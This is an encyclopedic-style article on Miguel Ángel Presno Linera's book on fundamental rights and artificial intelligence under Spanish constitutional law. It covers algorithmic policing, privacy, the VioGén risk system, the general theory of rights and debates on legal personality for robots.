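# Miguel Ángel Presno Linera's "Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial" (2022)

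## Origins and structure of the book, 2004–2022

*Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* ("Fundamental Rights and Artificial Intelligence") is a short book on constitutional law by the Spanish jurist Miguel Ángel Presno Linera. The legal publisher Marcial Pons and the Fundación Manuel Giménez Abad, which studies constitutional democracy, published it in 2022. Presno Linera teaches at the University of Oviedo, which made him full professor of constitutional law in September 2019, according to the *Resolución de 16 de septiembre de 2019, de la Universidad de Oviedo* (2019) in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado. His other work on law and technology includes studies of electronic voting and of blockchain in local democracy.

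Presno Linera argues in the book that binding law must govern artificial intelligence (AI) and that ethical guidelines are not enough. Cristián Pérez García (2023), in a review also titled *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, quotes the book's central demand for "legal provisions and not merely ethical dictates" for the development, deployment and use of AI. Presno Linera worries that the state, as it becomes digital, may stop being the state under law, democracy and guarantor of social welfare that the Spanish Constitution requires it to be. He uses the rights guaranteed by the Constitution to determine what the new law must protect.

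### What a fundamental right is

Spanish lawyers use "fundamental right" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Part I of the 1978 Constitution uses "right" for many things that differ considerably in legal force. Article 53 sets out the rules, and the Spanish government's English text, La Moncloa's *Part I Fundamental Rights and Duties*, gives it in full. The rights in Chapter 2, such as life, privacy, free expression, assembly and the vote, bind all public authorities. Parliament may regulate how people exercise them, but only by a statute that respects their "essential content". Citizens can defend equality and the rights in the chapter's first division through a fast procedure in the ordinary courts and, in some cases, an individual appeal to the Constitutional Court, the *recurso de amparo*.

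Chapter 3 provides weaker guarantees on matters such as health protection, housing and social security. Its principles guide legislation and judges, but a person can invoke them in court only as far as an implementing statute allows.

Lawyers disagree about why the stronger rights deserve to be called "fundamental". In the lecture *El fundamento de los derechos fundamentales*, Bastida Freijedo (2005), a fellow constitutional lawyer at Oviedo, argues that a right is fundamental because, and in so far as, it shares the Constitution's rank as supreme law. The holder can therefore rely on it directly, at least in its core, and parliament cannot abolish it. He rejects the older liberal view that these rights belong to human beings by nature and that a constitution merely recognises them. On his account, life is a fundamental right under Article 15, but the protection of health under Article 43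 is not, despite its undoubted importance, because the Constitution leaves its entire legal shape to the legislator. The drafters' political motive for including the right to life may have been that life is essential to human beings, but for Bastida the right's legal force comes from its position in the Constitution.

Direct reliance on constitutional rights has had practical results in Spain. In 1982 the Constitutional Court recognised a minimum content of the right to conscientious objection to military service before parliament had passed the statute regulating it. In 1994 the court held that the authorities could not require a licence for local cable television, because no statute existed under which anyone could obtain one, and requiring it would suppress freedom of expression altogether.

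An ordinary statutory right has no such protection, because the next parliamentary majority can repeal it. An ethical principle protects people even less, because a ministry or company can adopt one and later drop it, and nobody can go to court over the change.

Which rights count as fundamental is not entirely settled. When the Constitutional Court decides which rights require an organic law (a statute that needs an absolute majority in the lower house), it counts only those in Articles 15 to 29. Bastida Freijedo counts all the rights in Chapters 1 and 2. On his account, a right is fundamental because of its legal rank, so its holder need not be human, which matters for a book about machines. Companies can hold some fundamental rights, and he writes that in theory animals could too.

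Article 18.4 of Spain's 1978 Constitution already requires the law to restrict data processing to protect citizens' honour, their privacy and the full exercise of their rights.

### From the 2004 theory to a book on AI

Bastida gave his lecture in January 2005. The year before, he and five colleagues, including Presno Linera, had published *Teoría general de los derechos fundamentales en la Constitución española de 1978*. A general theory of fundamental rights covers the questions common to all such rights, rather than those peculiar to one, such as free speech or privacy. The common questions are who holds the right, whom it binds, what it protects, what powers it gives and how it can be enforced.

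The new book draws its theoretical frame from that collective work. The evidence is in Presno Linera's companion article, *Teoría general de los derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* (2022), published in the *Revista Jurídica de Asturias*. Its first note credits the 2004 study with everything in the article that concerns the general theory. He therefore came to AI with concepts that he and his co-authors had already worked out without machine learning in mind. These concepts had the advantage of giving the analysis order, since they had already been used for difficult cases such as the unborn, the dead and companies. Whether they also fit AI could not be settled from the theory in advance, and this question became the subject of the book's third chapter.

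In the years between, European lawmakers had begun to address AI. The companion article draws on the European Parliament's resolution on civil law rules on robotics (16 February 2017), the Council of Europe's study *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018) and the European Commission's White Paper on AI (19 February 2020). It also uses two Parliament resolutions of 20 October 2020, one on the ethical aspects of AI and one on civil liability, the Commission's draft AI regulation of 21 April 2021 (the 2021 proposal) and the Parliament's resolution on AI in a digital age (3 May 2022). None of these was binding law when Presno Linera wrote.

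In the acknowledgements, Presno Linera traces the book's immediate origin to a conversation with José Tudela Aranda at an academic event that the Fundación Manuel Giménez Abad held at the Monasterio de Piedra. Tudela Aranda is a legal counsel to the parliament of Aragon, the foundation's secretary general, and the director of the series in which the book was published. Presno Linera also thanks Susana Irene Díaz Rodríguez, a professor of computer science and AI who heads Oviedo's informatics department, and Fernando Miró Llinares, a professor of criminal law and criminology at Elche.

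The companion article came before the book. In it, Presno Linera calls the article a "first approach" and announces a continuation in book form with the same two publishers. The article cites the resolution of 3 May 2022, so he must have finished it in May 2022 or later.

Comparing the article's headings with those of the book's third chapter shows what Presno Linera changed. The book devotes a whole chapter to the particular rights, which the article covers in a single long paragraph of examples. The book also adds a section on human dignity and the free development of personality. The article's heading on the "social, democratic and digital" state has question marks around "digital", which he removed for the book.

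### Publication and page plan

The book belongs to the series Debates Constitucionales and has 144 pages. The imprint page is dated 2022, but a library record for the e-book, Presno Linera (2023), *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, dates both the electronic and print versions to 2023. The record and the imprint page have the same e-book number, so the two dates refer to one edition.

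Only the first fourteen pages of the book are openly available online. They contain the title pages, two epigraphs, the table of contents and the acknowledgements. An account of the chapters therefore has to rely on the table of contents, the summary in the University of Oviedo's repository record, *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, the companion article and two reviews. Pérez García's review quotes the book with page numbers, and Gulías Piñeiro (2024), in *Derechos Fundamentales e inteligencia artificial*, summarises it chapter by chapter.

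The companion article seems to match the third chapter closely, at least in the passages Pérez García quotes. The phrase about the three features of the state, on page 89 of the book, appears word for word in the article. The demand for legal provisions on AI (pages 89–90) is there too, but the article extends it to computing, robotics and related technologies. The book's question about rights for robots, on page 114, includes a definition of a robot that the article's version lacks. Presno Linera evidently revised as he went, so a point known only from the article may not be in the book.

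The table of contents gives the page on which each part begins. The lengths below are measured from one heading to the next, so they are approximate.

| Part of the book | Pages | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **Chapter I. AI and law: between science and fiction** | 15–22 | 8 |
| **Chapter II. AI and particular fundamental rights** | 23–82 | 60 |
| Opening pages | 23–24 | 2 |
| Personal liberty and fair trial (police and courts) | 25–36 | 12 |
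| Privacy, own image, data protection, secrecy of communications | 37–51 | 15 |
| Freedom of expression and information | 52–59 | 8 |
| Assembly, demonstration and strike | 60–63 | 4 |
| Ban on discrimination | 64–68 | 5 |
| Elections and referendums | 69–75 | 7 |
| Access to social benefits | 76–82 | 7 |
| **Chapter III. AI and the general theory of fundamental rights** | 83–134 | 52 |
| The social, democratic and digital state under law | 83–102 | 20 |
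| Human dignity and free development of personality | 103–106 | 4 |
| The two dimensions of fundamental rights | 107–111 | 5 |
| Who holds the rights, and whether robots could | 112–117 | 6 |
| Whom the rights bind | 118–122 | 5 |
| What the rights protect (their object) | 123–126 | 4 |
| What powers they give (their content) | 127–129 | 3 |
| Guarantees | 130–134 | 5 |

The survey of particular rights takes up half of the 120 pages of main text, and nearly half of that survey concerns the police, the courts and privacy. The longest section of the book, on the state, is about 20 pages, followed by the section on privacy at about 15.

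According to its repository summary, the third part of *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* examines the relation between AI and the general theory of fundamental rights, which had received less attention than AI's effects on particular rights. The distribution of pages is a little surprising given that focus. Of the third chapter's 52 pages, 20 cover the kind of state in which the rights operate. The six sections on the theory's own concepts, from the two dimensions to the guarantees, take up 28 pages, an average of under five each, and the section on the content of rights has only three.

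### The first chapter

Two epigraphs from science fiction precede the table of contents. In the first, from Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), someone asks whether the computer HAL has real emotions. The reply is that HAL acts as if it does, because its makers programmed it that way to make things easier for people, but that probably nobody can say whether it feels anything. The second is the "zeroth law" from Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), which forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, to let humanity come to harm. Presno Linera wants rules for the people and institutions that build and use the machine, rather than for the machine itself as in Asimov's law.

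The chapter's title, "between science and fiction", continues the theme. Gulías Piñeiro reports that the chapter runs from Dartmouth College, where the name "artificial intelligence" originated in the 1950s, to the present, when the technology is so advanced and widely used that legal regulation has become indispensable. The chapter is eight pages long, so it can do little more than outline that history.

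The book discusses at length how difficult it is to define AI. On page 15, in a sentence that Pérez García quotes, Presno Linera remarks that it is not always entirely clear what people mean when they talk about AI. The review says the book then interweaves technical and legal definitions.

In the companion article, Presno Linera chooses the definition of an AI system in Article 3 of the 2021 proposal, while noting that others are possible. Under that definition, an AI system is software, developed with one or more techniques, that can pursue a set of human-defined objectives by producing content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence the environment it interacts with.

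The definition does not require understanding or consciousness, so HAL's emotions are irrelevant. It covers both a modest program that recommends refusing someone a benefit and a far more impressive machine. It also assumes that human beings have set the objectives, so when the output does harm, a lawyer can look for the people who set them.

In a note, Presno Linera cites the European Parliament's warning, in its resolution of May 2022, that "AI" is an umbrella term for technologies that often have little in common. The Parliament distinguishes two approaches. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the dominant one was for programmers to write experts' knowledge down as rules, while since 2000 it has been learning from data. Systems that learn from data are more autonomous and more opaque, and their results can be harder to explain. This last difference is probably the more important one for a theory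 of rights, since a person who wants to contest a decision needs to know how it was made.

On page 20, Presno Linera says that he does not mean to offer answers, "not even embryonic ones", to what Pérez García calls the underlying problem. The reviewer finds that the definitions do not always go as deep as one might wish, but he defends this restraint because the metaphysical questions are as distracting as they are interesting and AI is already here. He argues that if lawyers waited for complete clarity before bringing AI under the law, AI would most likely end up dominating us.

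That defence is hard to reconcile with the start of the same review, where Pérez García insists that a definition that does not capture what AI is makes a poor foundation. But the defence seems the better of his two positions for a book about regulation. A statute has to specify which systems it covers, and the 2021 proposal attempted to do so without a theory of intelligence.

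## How AI affects particular rights: the second chapter

Presno Linera sorts the rights that AI affects into seven groups, which Pérez García describes as a detailed catalogue of violations. Presno Linera also sees benefits. In the companion article, he quotes the European Commission, which expects AI to make diagnoses more accurate and Europeans safer but warns of opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal use. He offers that article's list of affected rights only as examples.

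### Police and courts

The chapter begins with personal liberty and the right to a fair trial. Police forces use software to forecast where crimes will happen or who may commit them, and judges in some countries consult a computed risk score before deciding on bail or parole. Gulías Piñeiro reports that such systems are increasingly common and that it remains unsettled how far they should be used.

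These scores have serious defenders. Gordo and Rubio-Martín (2024), in *Incertidumbres algorítmicas en torno a las violencias de género*, collect the arguments that scores may be more accurate and consistent than human judgement and that their designers can readjust them. Some American jurisdictions adopted them to replace cash bail, which was itself strongly biased.

The problem starts with the records a system learns from. Suppose people commit 100 drug offences a year in each of two districts. Police patrol the first more heavily, so they record 60 offences there and 40 in the second. Software trained on these records estimates that the first district has 60 per cent of the drug crime and recommends sending it 60 per cent of the patrols. Officers find offences where they look, so the next year's records again show 60 and 40, and the forecast appears correct. If commanders then send even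 more patrols to the first district, the gap in recorded offences widens, even though nobody there has changed their behaviour.

Pérez García finds this loop in the book's sections on police and courts (p. 26) and social benefits (from p. 77). In his summary, the machine helps to preserve past situations that people want to change. Cueto Santa Eugenia (2025), in *Herramientas de predicción criminal y su impacto en nuestro proceso penal*, describes the same effect for groups of people. She writes that where police and courts have acted on racial or economic prejudice, a system trained on their files tends to copy and amplify it. She adds that judges, prosecutors and police officers have unconscious prejudices too, so the system should be compared with them rather than with a perfectly impartial official.

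The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Gordo and Rubio-Martín cite a 2016 investigation by Angwin and colleagues, who found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people.

### Why seeing the data is not enough

According to Pérez García, Presno Linera treats explainability as a quality every AI system must have (page 36). People must know not only which data the machine has (page 51) but also how it weighs and interprets them and how it reaches its conclusions (from page 33).

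Suppose a program scores defendants by multiplying their previous arrests and their months out of work by separate weights and adding the results. A man with two arrests and ten months without work scores 10 if the weights are 5 and 0, and 12 if they are both 1. The totals are close, but with the first weights only his arrests count, while with the second his unemployment supplies ten of the twelve points, and his lawyer could argue that the court is penalising him for being poor. Without the weights, the lawyer does not know which argument to make. A system that learns from data may have millions of weights, and a judge would learn little from them even if they were all published. The defence therefore has to demand reasons that a person can follow and dispute.

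Courts have not always insisted on this. Cueto Santa Eugenia discusses the American case *State v. Loomis*, in which the court held that using an algorithmic forecast of reoffending did not violate the defendant's rights. The court did acknowledge that the secrecy of the method raised serious doubts about its accuracy. Gordo and Rubio-Martín note that several of the American tools are commercial products with secret source code.

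Pérez García goes further and says the real worry is opacity rather than bias. He argues that an openly racist policeman is a less serious problem than one who can hide his racism, and that engineers can correct a biased system once somebody has noticed the bias. This is a good argument for explainability, but it understates the harm of the bias itself. A defendant whom a judge wrongly keeps in prison has lost his liberty whether or not anyone can see why, and an explanation helps him only if somebody acts on it. In the companion article, Presno Linera lists binding rules that were still missing in 2022, including rules on the transparency of algorithms, effective remedies for bias, and the use of AI by police and courts.

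### Private life and consent

The second group consists of privacy, the right to one's own image, data protection and the secrecy of communications. Gulías Piñeiro thinks AI may affect these rights the most. She mentions people's control over their data through consent and transparency, their power to decide how others publish their image, and the need to limit mass intrusion into communications.

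Consent protects people when they know what they are giving away, but AI makes this harder to know by combining data. A woman might let a supermarket record her purchases, a telephone company store her movements and a fitness app log her sleep. None of these records reveals much by itself. A company that obtains all three can compare her data with that of thousands of people whose medical history it knows, and calculate that she is probably pregnant or has a particular illness. She agreed to let each company collect her data, but nobody asked her about the conclusion, which she could hardly have foreseen. Being careful with her own data helps only a little, because the company learned what to look for from other people's data and needs just a few facts about her.

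The same thing happens with facts that designers deliberately leave out of a system. Gordo and Rubio-Martín report Bernard Harcourt's argument that a criminal record, one of the main predictors in American risk tools, is also an indirect indicator of race. Removing the question about race therefore does not remove its influence on the score.

The remark on page 51 also applies here. A person who obtains a copy of her data will find her purchases, journeys and hours of sleep, but may not find that the company inferred from them that she is pregnant. She needs to know what the company inferred. Inferring a hidden condition from scattered signs is not harmful in itself, since AI could produce the better diagnoses that the Commission expects in the same way.

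### Expression, assembly and strike

On freedom of expression and information, Gulías Piñeiro reports that AI makes it easier for people to express themselves and to find and spread news. But she worries that the algorithm may make choices for users without their noticing and expose them to less varied content.

The narrowing happens gradually. A platform has far more material than anyone can read, so its software ranks the items for each user. It records what she opens and how long she stays, estimates what she will open next, and puts similar items at the top. She chooses mostly from the top because that is what she sees. Her choices then become the data for the next ranking, and those data don't include material she might have liked but never saw. The same feedback problem arises with police patrols. According to Pérez García, pages 55 to 59 of the book cover the use of such information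 for unfair commercial ends.

The chapter's shortest section covers the fourth group, the rights to assemble, demonstrate and strike. In the companion article, Presno Linera groups the right to strike with trade union freedom, as an example of how AI affects people at work as well as in the street. An employer could use software to predict which employees will join a strike. Cameras with biometric identification can identify people at a demonstration, and those who expect this may stay at home.

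More accurate software would not remove this danger. Gordo and Rubio-Martín cite a test by Buolamwini and Gebru in which commercial facial recognition programs made errors for 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Some researchers want more varied training data to close such gaps. Others reply that better recognition can make discrimination worse when authorities use it to watch ethnic minorities. The second group has the stronger case for demonstrators, because the prospect of being correctly identified deters them.

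### Discrimination

Presno Linera concedes on page 64, in a passage that Pérez García quotes, that prejudice is a risk in every human activity. But with AI, the same prejudice can affect far more people, and the social controls that govern human behaviour are missing.

An official who dislikes immigrants harms the people who come to his desk, but his colleagues may notice, his superiors can discipline him, and an applicant who appeals will probably reach somebody with different views. If a ministry installs one biased program in every office, an applicant meets the same bias at every desk. The program also lacks the embarrassment and concern for reputation that might restrain an official.

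Centralisation has an advantage too, since engineers can correct one program faster than a ministry can reform thousands of officials. But somebody must first detect the error, which is another reason explainability matters. Gulías Piñeiro also mentions a problem that better data would not solve. Some legal concepts, such as good faith or good conduct, require assessing the person, and algorithms lack the empathy that a human can bring to that assessment.

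### Elections and social benefits

The section on elections and referendums applies the problem of ranking to politics. According to Gulías Piñeiro, AI can lead people with no strong preference to favour one option, and can enclose those who already have a view in an "ideological bubble". Undecided voters who search for information tend to read the first results, so whoever controls the order can influence which arguments they see. Committed voters see more and more material that agrees with them. Campaigns can also use inferred data to send each voter the message most likely to persuade them, a practice related to the collection of political opinions that the Constitutional Court considered in judgment 76/2019.

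Gulías Piñeiro argues that AI can harm both private life and the foundations of the democratic state. Neither she nor Pérez García cites a measurement of how many votes it changes, though the size of that effect matters a good deal for deciding how strict the law should be.

The last group concerns access to social benefits, where authorities use AI to grant, refuse or withdraw aid and services. Gulías Piñeiro lists social protection, non-discrimination, human dignity and access to the courts as the rights at risk when an algorithm replaces the responsible official. Most social benefits rest only on ordinary statutes, so a family that loses its housing aid may have no fundamental right to the money. It does have fundamental rights to equal treatment and to court review, but these are hard to use when the authority doesn't explain its decision. Biased records also cause harm here. If inspectors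 have mostly investigated one neighbourhood for fraud, a system trained on their findings will direct them to the same neighbourhood again.

### A Spanish example: VioGén

After the book, Presno Linera examined one system in detail in *Policía predictiva y prevención de la violencia de género* (2023), an article in the journal *IDP*. Spanish police have used this system, VioGén, since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. In *Digitalización y algoritmización de la justicia*, the issue's editor, Miró-Llinares (2023), describes the article as both an account and a critical analysis of the tool. Neither review of the book mentions VioGén.

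Gordo and Rubio-Martín explain how the system works. An officer of the National Police, the Civil Guard or certain regional and local forces goes through a questionnaire with the woman. Software then calculates her level of risk by comparing her with groups of people who have experienced different levels of danger, and the police use the result to help decide how to protect her. Courts, prosecutors, prisons and social services can also consult the system.

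Miró-Llinares points out that VioGén is algorithmic but does not rely on AI. The human-rights assessment *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* likewise classes only VeriPol as AI among the three systems it covers. The distinction matters less to the woman whose risk is assessed than to a lawyer, because a questionnaire with fixed statistical weights can also repeat bias, and its result can be just as hard to contest if the weights are secret.

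Bias can enter before the software calculates anything. Farías Pereira argues that criminal law's stereotypes about victims of gender violence can influence how police collect the data, and therefore how the whole system works. For instance, an officer who expects a real victim to be visibly frightened may take a calm woman's answers less seriously, and the software will process his entries as if they were accurate.

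A human makes the final decision, but that may be a weak safeguard. In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) says that public employees who depart from such a score have to justify it in writing and take the blame if the case ends badly, while those who follow it can attribute the same outcome to the protocol. He also reports that people accept a system's recommendation 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but this figure comes from a commercial AI firm and is not specific to VioGén, so it is weaker evidence than the incentives he describes.

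A woman can be killed if the system underestimates her risk. Morondo Taramundi reports the alarm in Spain when it emerged that the system had rated many murdered women as medium or low risk.

That fact is disturbing, but it does not alone show that VioGén predicts badly. elDiario.es' *El Sistema VioGén cuenta con 949 casos activos* (2026) gives a national total of 106,972 active cases in October 2026. RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) counts at least 50 women killed by partners or former partners in the year up to 1 December. Even if all of them had active cases, that would be about one case in 2,100, and any scale will miss many events that rare unless it puts a very large number of women in the top category. A better test would compare the rate of killings at each risk level. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, in *Policía predictiva*, complain that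 researchers outside the Interior Ministry have too little data to check for poor predictions or unequal treatment of particular groups.

The system is now in its second version, VioGén 2. In *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, Bolaños (2026) interviews a prosecutor who considers it a "good" tool, but the units that should assess victims are overloaded or do not yet exist. On 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced a new police assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that the ministry has studied dozens of murders and attempted murders but is still preparing the protocol, which the next government will have to introduce.

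### The missing right to life

Pérez García objects that none of the chapter's seven headings mentions the right to life. He asks whether an AI system could refuse a patient a heart transplant on the basis of his medical history, and who could prove the system wrong when it has analysed thousands of cases and has more data than any specialist. He extends the question to abortion and euthanasia, where a program might take a woman's income or a patient's age into account. He thinks people will be tempted to delegate such decisions to a machine because it has no conscience or remorse and nobody will reproach it.

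He concedes that the book touches on the related right to health on page 109 and supplies the tools for analysing these cases. He thinks it gives readers all the premises they need to draw the conclusion themselves. In the transplant case, they would ask which data the system used, how it weighed them, whether unequal treatment of earlier patients had shaped its estimates, and which doctor is responsible for the refusal.

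The objection still has legal force. In Spain, life is a fundamental right but health protection is not, so a patient who can describe the refusal as a threat to his life has a much stronger claim than one who can appeal only to his health. The problem also extends beyond hospitals, since a woman may die if VioGén underestimates her risk.

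## AI and the general theory of fundamental rights: the third chapter

A right protects a patient or a demonstrator against an AI system only if some rule binds the people who run it. Presno Linera therefore starts the general part of the book with a call to turn "specific mandates and prohibitions" into genuine legal norms (p. 87, quoted in Pérez García).

### Charters, statutes and constitutions

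In the companion article, Presno Linera compares what three countries did in 2021. The Spanish government completed a Charter of Digital Rights on 14 July. He writes that it has no legal value. Its drafters similarly explained that the charter describes how existing rights apply in digital settings and suggests policies, without creating fundamental rights or laying down legal norms.

Two months earlier, Portugal had passed a charter as an ordinary statute, Law 27/2021. Under its Article 9, anyone who uses an algorithm to make decisions that significantly affect people must tell them so. The people affected must be able to appeal, and the decision must be open to audit. A family in Lisbon whose application for housing aid is refused in a decision made by a program can cite Article 9 in court, while a family in Madrid has to build its case from general administrative law because it cannot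 cite the Spanish charter.

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021. Under the new text, science and technology must respect people's physical and mental integrity, and the legislature must protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Presno Linera connects the amendment with a Columbia University group's campaign for "neurorights", which would legally protect mental privacy, free will and personal identity, among other things.

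The contrast is fair, though the Portuguese and Chilean texts are less complete than they look. Article 9 of the Portuguese text makes appeals and audits available "in the terms provided by law", so much depends on other statutes, and the Chilean amendment also leaves the conditions to legislation. "Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial" compares the wording of the three texts and gives no case of a court applying any of them.

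Spain did have some binding rules, such as a 2018 organic law that covers net neutrality, the right to disconnect from work, and workplace privacy from cameras and location tracking. The companion article's list of missing AI rules also includes appeals against automated decisions, duties for developers, liability and a national supervisory authority. Presno Linera also cites a lawyer who disagrees with him. Daniel García San José thinks international regulation of AI should move past the distinction between binding and non-binding law. Presno Linera doesn't answer this view, though the family in Madrid is the obvious objection to it.

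### Why the state is "digital"

Article 1.1 of the Cortes Generales' *Constitución Española* (1978) makes Spain a social and democratic state under the rule of law. Presno Linera adds "digital" to this formula. He seems to use the word to describe what is happening to the state, not to add a fourth principle with its own requirements. Gulías Piñeiro links the word to control by dominant technology platforms. Presno Linera discusses the state's other three features in turn because he fears digitalisation may weaken them.

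The rule of law requires officials to act under legal rules and courts to check that they do. The companion article gives the example of the Spanish tax agency, which intended, in its plan for 2020–2023, to finish automating its procedures with the help of AI and promised taxpayers uniform treatment. But if a program applies a deduction incorrectly, it does so for everyone who claims it, and a taxpayer needs a judge who can rule that it is wrong. According to Pérez García, Presno Linera extends this control on page 96 of the book to the authorities that supervise AI, whose decisions must also be open to challenge in court.

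On democracy, Presno Linera calls for a minimum of equality between electoral competitors and for openness about campaign spending, messages and the algorithms behind digital advertising. He is unenthusiastic about voting by computer. He notes that Estonia does it, but he doesn't expect electronic or blockchain voting to increase participation much in Spain, even though postal voting there has serious shortcomings.

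The social state has to spend money on digital access, because people can use digital services only if somebody teaches them how and they can afford the equipment. Presno Linera therefore regards access as something that public authorities must partly provide. Pérez García finds the same point in the book (pages 101–102 and 129) but questions its premise. People can share out access to AI equally only if they control AI, and he is not sure that they always will.

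### Parliamentary resolutions and precaution

Presno Linera supports his demand for legal rules largely with documents that are not themselves law. The companion article quotes the European Parliament's resolutions at length, for example to show that lawmakers "must address" the risks of automated decisions and that high-risk uses should face stricter rules than low-risk ones. Gulías Piñeiro reports that the book also uses the ethical guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI.

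Someone who wants binding rules can consistently take their substance from non-binding texts, but relying on those texts weakens the theory in places. The article's section on whom the rights bind mostly quotes the European Parliament's resolution of 20 October 2020 on the ethics of AI. Readers learn what the Parliament wanted from developers and users, but less about which of those duties already follow from the Spanish Constitution.

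The precautionary principle has a firmer place in his argument. The article quotes the European Commission's 2000 version, under which authorities may rely on the principle when they have identified potentially dangerous effects but scientific assessment cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. For example, if a police force wants software that might identify the wrong people, and nobody yet knows how often it will, the legislator need not wait for wrongful arrests before acting. Based on this principle, the Parliament wanted public authorities to assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before deploying them.

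Presno Linera also finds the precautionary principle in Article 18 of the Constitution, whose fourth paragraph requires the law to limit the use of computing. This reading is generous, because the paragraph tells the legislator to act before any particular harm occurs but does not mention scientific uncertainty. The principle is also a better guide to when lawmakers should act than to how far they should go. On how far to go, Presno Linera cites the Parliament's requirement that AI legislation be necessary and proportionate.

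### Dignity as a minimum

The book's section on dignity, as Gulías Piñeiro reports it, centers on a "mínimum invulnerable" that must stay intact however far the law restricts individual rights because of AI. Intelligent systems may extend what people can do, but their use may not involve contempt for the esteem that a person deserves as a human being. She takes that wording from the Constitutional Court's judgment 120/1990.

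Article 10 of the Constitution names dignity as a foundation of political order. The fast procedure and the *recurso de amparo* do not cover that article, so a person cannot use either by invoking dignity alone. In practice she would have to claim a breach of another right, such as privacy or equality, and argue that dignity sets a minimum below which the law may not reduce that right.

### What changes for the individual and for the legislator

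Constitutional lawyers distinguish a fundamental right's subjective dimension, as a claim that an individual can assert, from its objective dimension, as a norm that public authorities must protect and promote throughout the legal order. The companion article takes this distinction from the German Constitutional Court's *Lüth* judgment of 15 January 1958. Erich Lüth had called for a boycott of a film by a director who had worked for the Nazis, and a civil court had ordered him to stop. The Constitutional Court held that fundamental rights influence every area of law, so they also guide parliament when it legislates and judges when they decide private disputes. Spain's Constitutional Court adopted the same distinction in 1981.

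Presno Linera argues that AI, at least as it stood in 2022, left the subjective dimension of fundamental rights essentially unchanged and could even help people exercise their rights more fully. In his view, AI transforms the objective dimension, because legislators and officials have to do much more to protect the same rights.

His main evidence is a case about elections. In 2018 the Spanish parliament allowed political parties to collect personal data on people's political opinions in their electoral activities if they offered "adequate safeguards". The ombudsman (Defensor del Pueblo) challenged the provision, and the Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) annulled it in judgment 76/2019 for three separate breaches of Articles 18.4 and 53.1. Parliament had named no purpose beyond a vague "public interest", had set hardly any conditions for collecting the data, and had not laid down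 the safeguards itself.

The government's lawyer replied that the safeguards already existed in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and in Spain's own data protection law. The Tribunal Constitucional pointed out that these laws have 99 and 97 articles and that neither deals specifically with safeguards for political opinions, so somebody other than parliament would have had to choose the relevant rules. The data protection agency had also published a circular to fill the gap, but the court held that an agency cannot create safeguards that the Constitution requires to be set by statute.

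This judgment supports Presno Linera's case more strongly than the European resolutions do, because if an agency's official circular cannot replace a statute, a company's code of ethics certainly cannot. But the court was judging a law that authorised political parties to use sensitive data, and it did not hold that parliament must legislate whenever a new technology threatens a right.

The claim about the subjective dimension is harder to accept as it stands. Later in the article, Presno Linera writes that people who do not know how others process their data, and cannot see, correct or delete them, no longer control those data and have no genuine fundamental right protecting them. Much has changed for these people, though he could reply that their legal claim is the same as before and that the legislator has failed to make it usable. That reply is consistent with his theory, but it means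 that the two dimensions depend on each other more than the contrast between them suggests.

The objective dimension also affects relations between private parties. "Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial" proposes requiring employers to tell workers before introducing AI, and companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with a machine. It also mentions personalised pricing, which can hide discrimination because a customer who sees only her own price can't tell that others pay less.

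### Cyborgs, companies and robots

According to the companion article, human beings hold fundamental rights under Spanish law from birth to death. The Constitutional Court has refused these rights to the unborn and the dead, although the law protects both in other ways. Having technology in the body does not change this. The article gives the example of Neil Harbisson, an artist with an electronic eye attached to his head. In 2004 the British government refused to renew his passport because of the device. He argued that it was part of his body, and the government eventually accepted a photograph that showed it.

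A harder case is a cyborg who competes for a civil service job with an artificially improved memory. Article 23.2 guarantees access to public posts "in conditions of equality", and Presno Linera suggests that this right might not protect the use of such an advantage unless every candidate could have it and the rules allowed it. Pérez García objects that study and training are artificial too. He says that without a firm metaphysical basis nobody can reproach the cyborg, who can tell the other candidates to do the same, as any champion could. But most of them can't do the same, and an examining board can forbid implants as it forbids notes, with a fair rule that applies to all the candidates, without needing a theory of human nature.

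To discuss robot rights, Presno Linera uses a scheme by the philosopher David Gunkel, who separates the question of whether robots *can* have rights from whether they *should*. The answers to these two questions combine in four ways.

| Can they? | Should they? | The position |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Robots will never be capable of holding rights, so nobody should treat them as if they were. |
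| Yes | Yes | They do not qualify now, but rights will make sense once machines acquire new capacities. |
| Yes | No | Engineers could build a machine that qualifies, but that is no reason to do so. |
| No | Yes | Robots lack what makes a full moral person, but people should still give them some moral or legal status. |

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually giving the most complex autonomous robots a special legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. In October 2020 the Parliament found this unnecessary, because somebody has nearly always built, deployed or interfered with the system, and the people who create, maintain or control a risk should pay for the harm. Presno Linera interprets this as a move from "can and should" to "can but should not".

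That probably overstates the first position. In 2017 the Parliament listed electronic personality as one of several solutions to study, and wanted it mainly as a way to compensate victims. A robot that owes damages has a duty, but not necessarily any rights. Even legal personality would not bring every fundamental right. Spanish companies have legal personality, and the Constitutional Court has recognised their rights to honour and to the inviolability of their premises, but it has not recognised a right to privacy for them, and they cannot have a right to life.

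Pérez García is more open to granting AI legal personality. He agrees with Presno Linera that the legal order itself creates the legal concept of a person (page 116), and concludes that legislators grant personality according to convenience. They could grant it to an angel, but that would be absurd, because angels do not make contracts. An AI system may one day act in legal and commercial life, so granting it personality might be convenient even if, metaphysically, it is only an inert substance.

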